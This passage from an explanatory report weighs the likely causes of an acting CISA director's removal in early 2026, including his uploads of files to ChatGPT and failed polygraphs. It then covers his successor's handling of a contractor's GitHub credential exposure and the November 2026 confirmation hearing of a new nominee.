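| Polygraph and suspensions | July and August 2025 | 21 December 2025 | 67 days |
| Uploads to ChatGPT | Summer 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 30 days |
| First attempt to move Costello | January 2026 | By 21 January 2026 | At least 36 days |
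| Second attempt to move Costello | February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | Hours |

Costello's removal was the most recent event before Gottumukkala lost the post, but that doesn't show that it was the cause or that the uploads played no part. A minister may decide to remove an official in January and wait until February for a replacement, or may tolerate three embarrassing stories and remove the official after the fourth.

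Trump's announcement about Noem, the public claim of a second failed polygraph and the clearing of the staff all came after 26 February, so none of them can have caused the removal. Noem's weakening position may still have mattered before Trump acted.

The uploads alone are unlikely to have cost Gottumukkala his post. Senior DHS officials reportedly reviewed them after the alerts in August, and he stayed for more than six months. The department could have removed him then if it had considered the uploads reason enough. The main change between August and February was that the public found out. The uploads therefore more likely hurt him because they became one of several news stories about him than because they were a security violation.

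The review's findings are unpublished, so it may have continued until February, or reached a harsh conclusion that DHS did not disclose. But if DHS had just found serious misconduct, it would have been taking a risk by giving Gottumukkala another post at headquarters and issuing a statement of praise that a leaked report could contradict.

Another possible cause is the 210-day limit on acting directors, since Gottumukkala had served about nine months. But the limit may not have applied while Plankey's nomination, which Trump had resubmitted in January, was pending. It also cannot explain why Gottumukkala lost the deputy's job, which has no such limit.

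No disciplinary finding against him over the uploads is known, and DHS has not said that it considered one. His reassignment is not a finding of misconduct, and Public Citizen's call for his dismissal is not evidence that DHS agreed. It is also unclear how the department resolved the polygraph matter in his own case. Walkinshaw's group wrote that failing such a test should lead to a review of the person's clearance, and asked whether one had taken place.

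Thompson's statements suggest that Gottumukkala would have faced pressure to leave even if he had never used ChatGPT. After the removal, Thompson said he had made his concerns about Gottumukkala's leadership clear "time and again". The January story was easy for people outside the government to understand, and it led a senior Republican to ask for records. Gottumukkala was already in a weak position, and the story may have been decisive, but the public evidence cannot establish whether he would have kept the post without it.

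### CISA's leadership since

Andersen came to the job with much more relevant experience. He had been chief information officer of the Coast Guard and the Navy, had worked on cybersecurity at the Department of Energy, and had run CISA's cybersecurity division since September 2025.

He soon had to deal with a security failure of his own. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that CISA login details had been stored in a public collection of files on GitHub. According to the reports, summarised in Grassley's June letter, an employee of the contractor Nightwing kept the collection under the name "Private-CISA". It included passwords for many internal systems and digital keys to sensitive accounts on Amazon's government cloud service. The contractor's GitHub page went offline after two security companies alerted CISA, but the keys reportedly kept working for another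 48 hours. CISA said there was "no indication" that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, sent Andersen a dozen questions the day after the first report. Grassley followed with six, asking how long the passwords had been public, whether CISA had replaced them all, and what rules governed contractors' use of public platforms.

On the published facts, this exposure was more dangerous than the uploads. Anyone could have found the GitHub page, and a working key can give direct access to a system, whereas Gottumukkala's files went to one company and nobody is known to have obtained them from it. Yet Andersen kept his job. In November, Garbarino told Starks that Andersen was doing "an excellent job" and that he would gladly support Andersen's nomination. Thompson credited Andersen with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership".

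The comparison is imperfect because a contractor's employee exposed the passwords, while Gottumukkala reportedly uploaded the files himself. But it suggests that an acting director can survive a serious lapse at the agency if he has the confidence of his staff and both parties. Gottumukkala had lost much of that confidence before the public learned about the uploads.

In early March, Plankey left an advisory role at the Coast Guard to satisfy a senator who was holding up his nomination, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Mullin’s appointment to lead DHS raises questions about future of CISA* (2026). He withdrew in April. Mullin said in June that a new nominee was coming soon, but Trump did not nominate LoSapio until 9 November.

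LoSapio has the security background that Gottumukkala lacked. He has been Palantir's chief information security officer since September 2024 and ran its network security team for seven years before that. However, he appears never to have worked in government and has little management experience, according to *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller, 2026).

At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised to find the gaps the cuts had left at CISA and report back to the Senate Homeland Security Committee (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He gave only general answers about how he would rebuild the agency, according to Geller (2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). He also denied that the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were an attack.

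That denial may have lost him votes. After the hearing, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold can delay a vote for months, though it does not defeat a nominee. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Hassan will then chair the committee that questioned him. Andersen was still acting director at the hearing, and if having a nominee stops the 210-day clock, he can stay in that role while the Senate decides.
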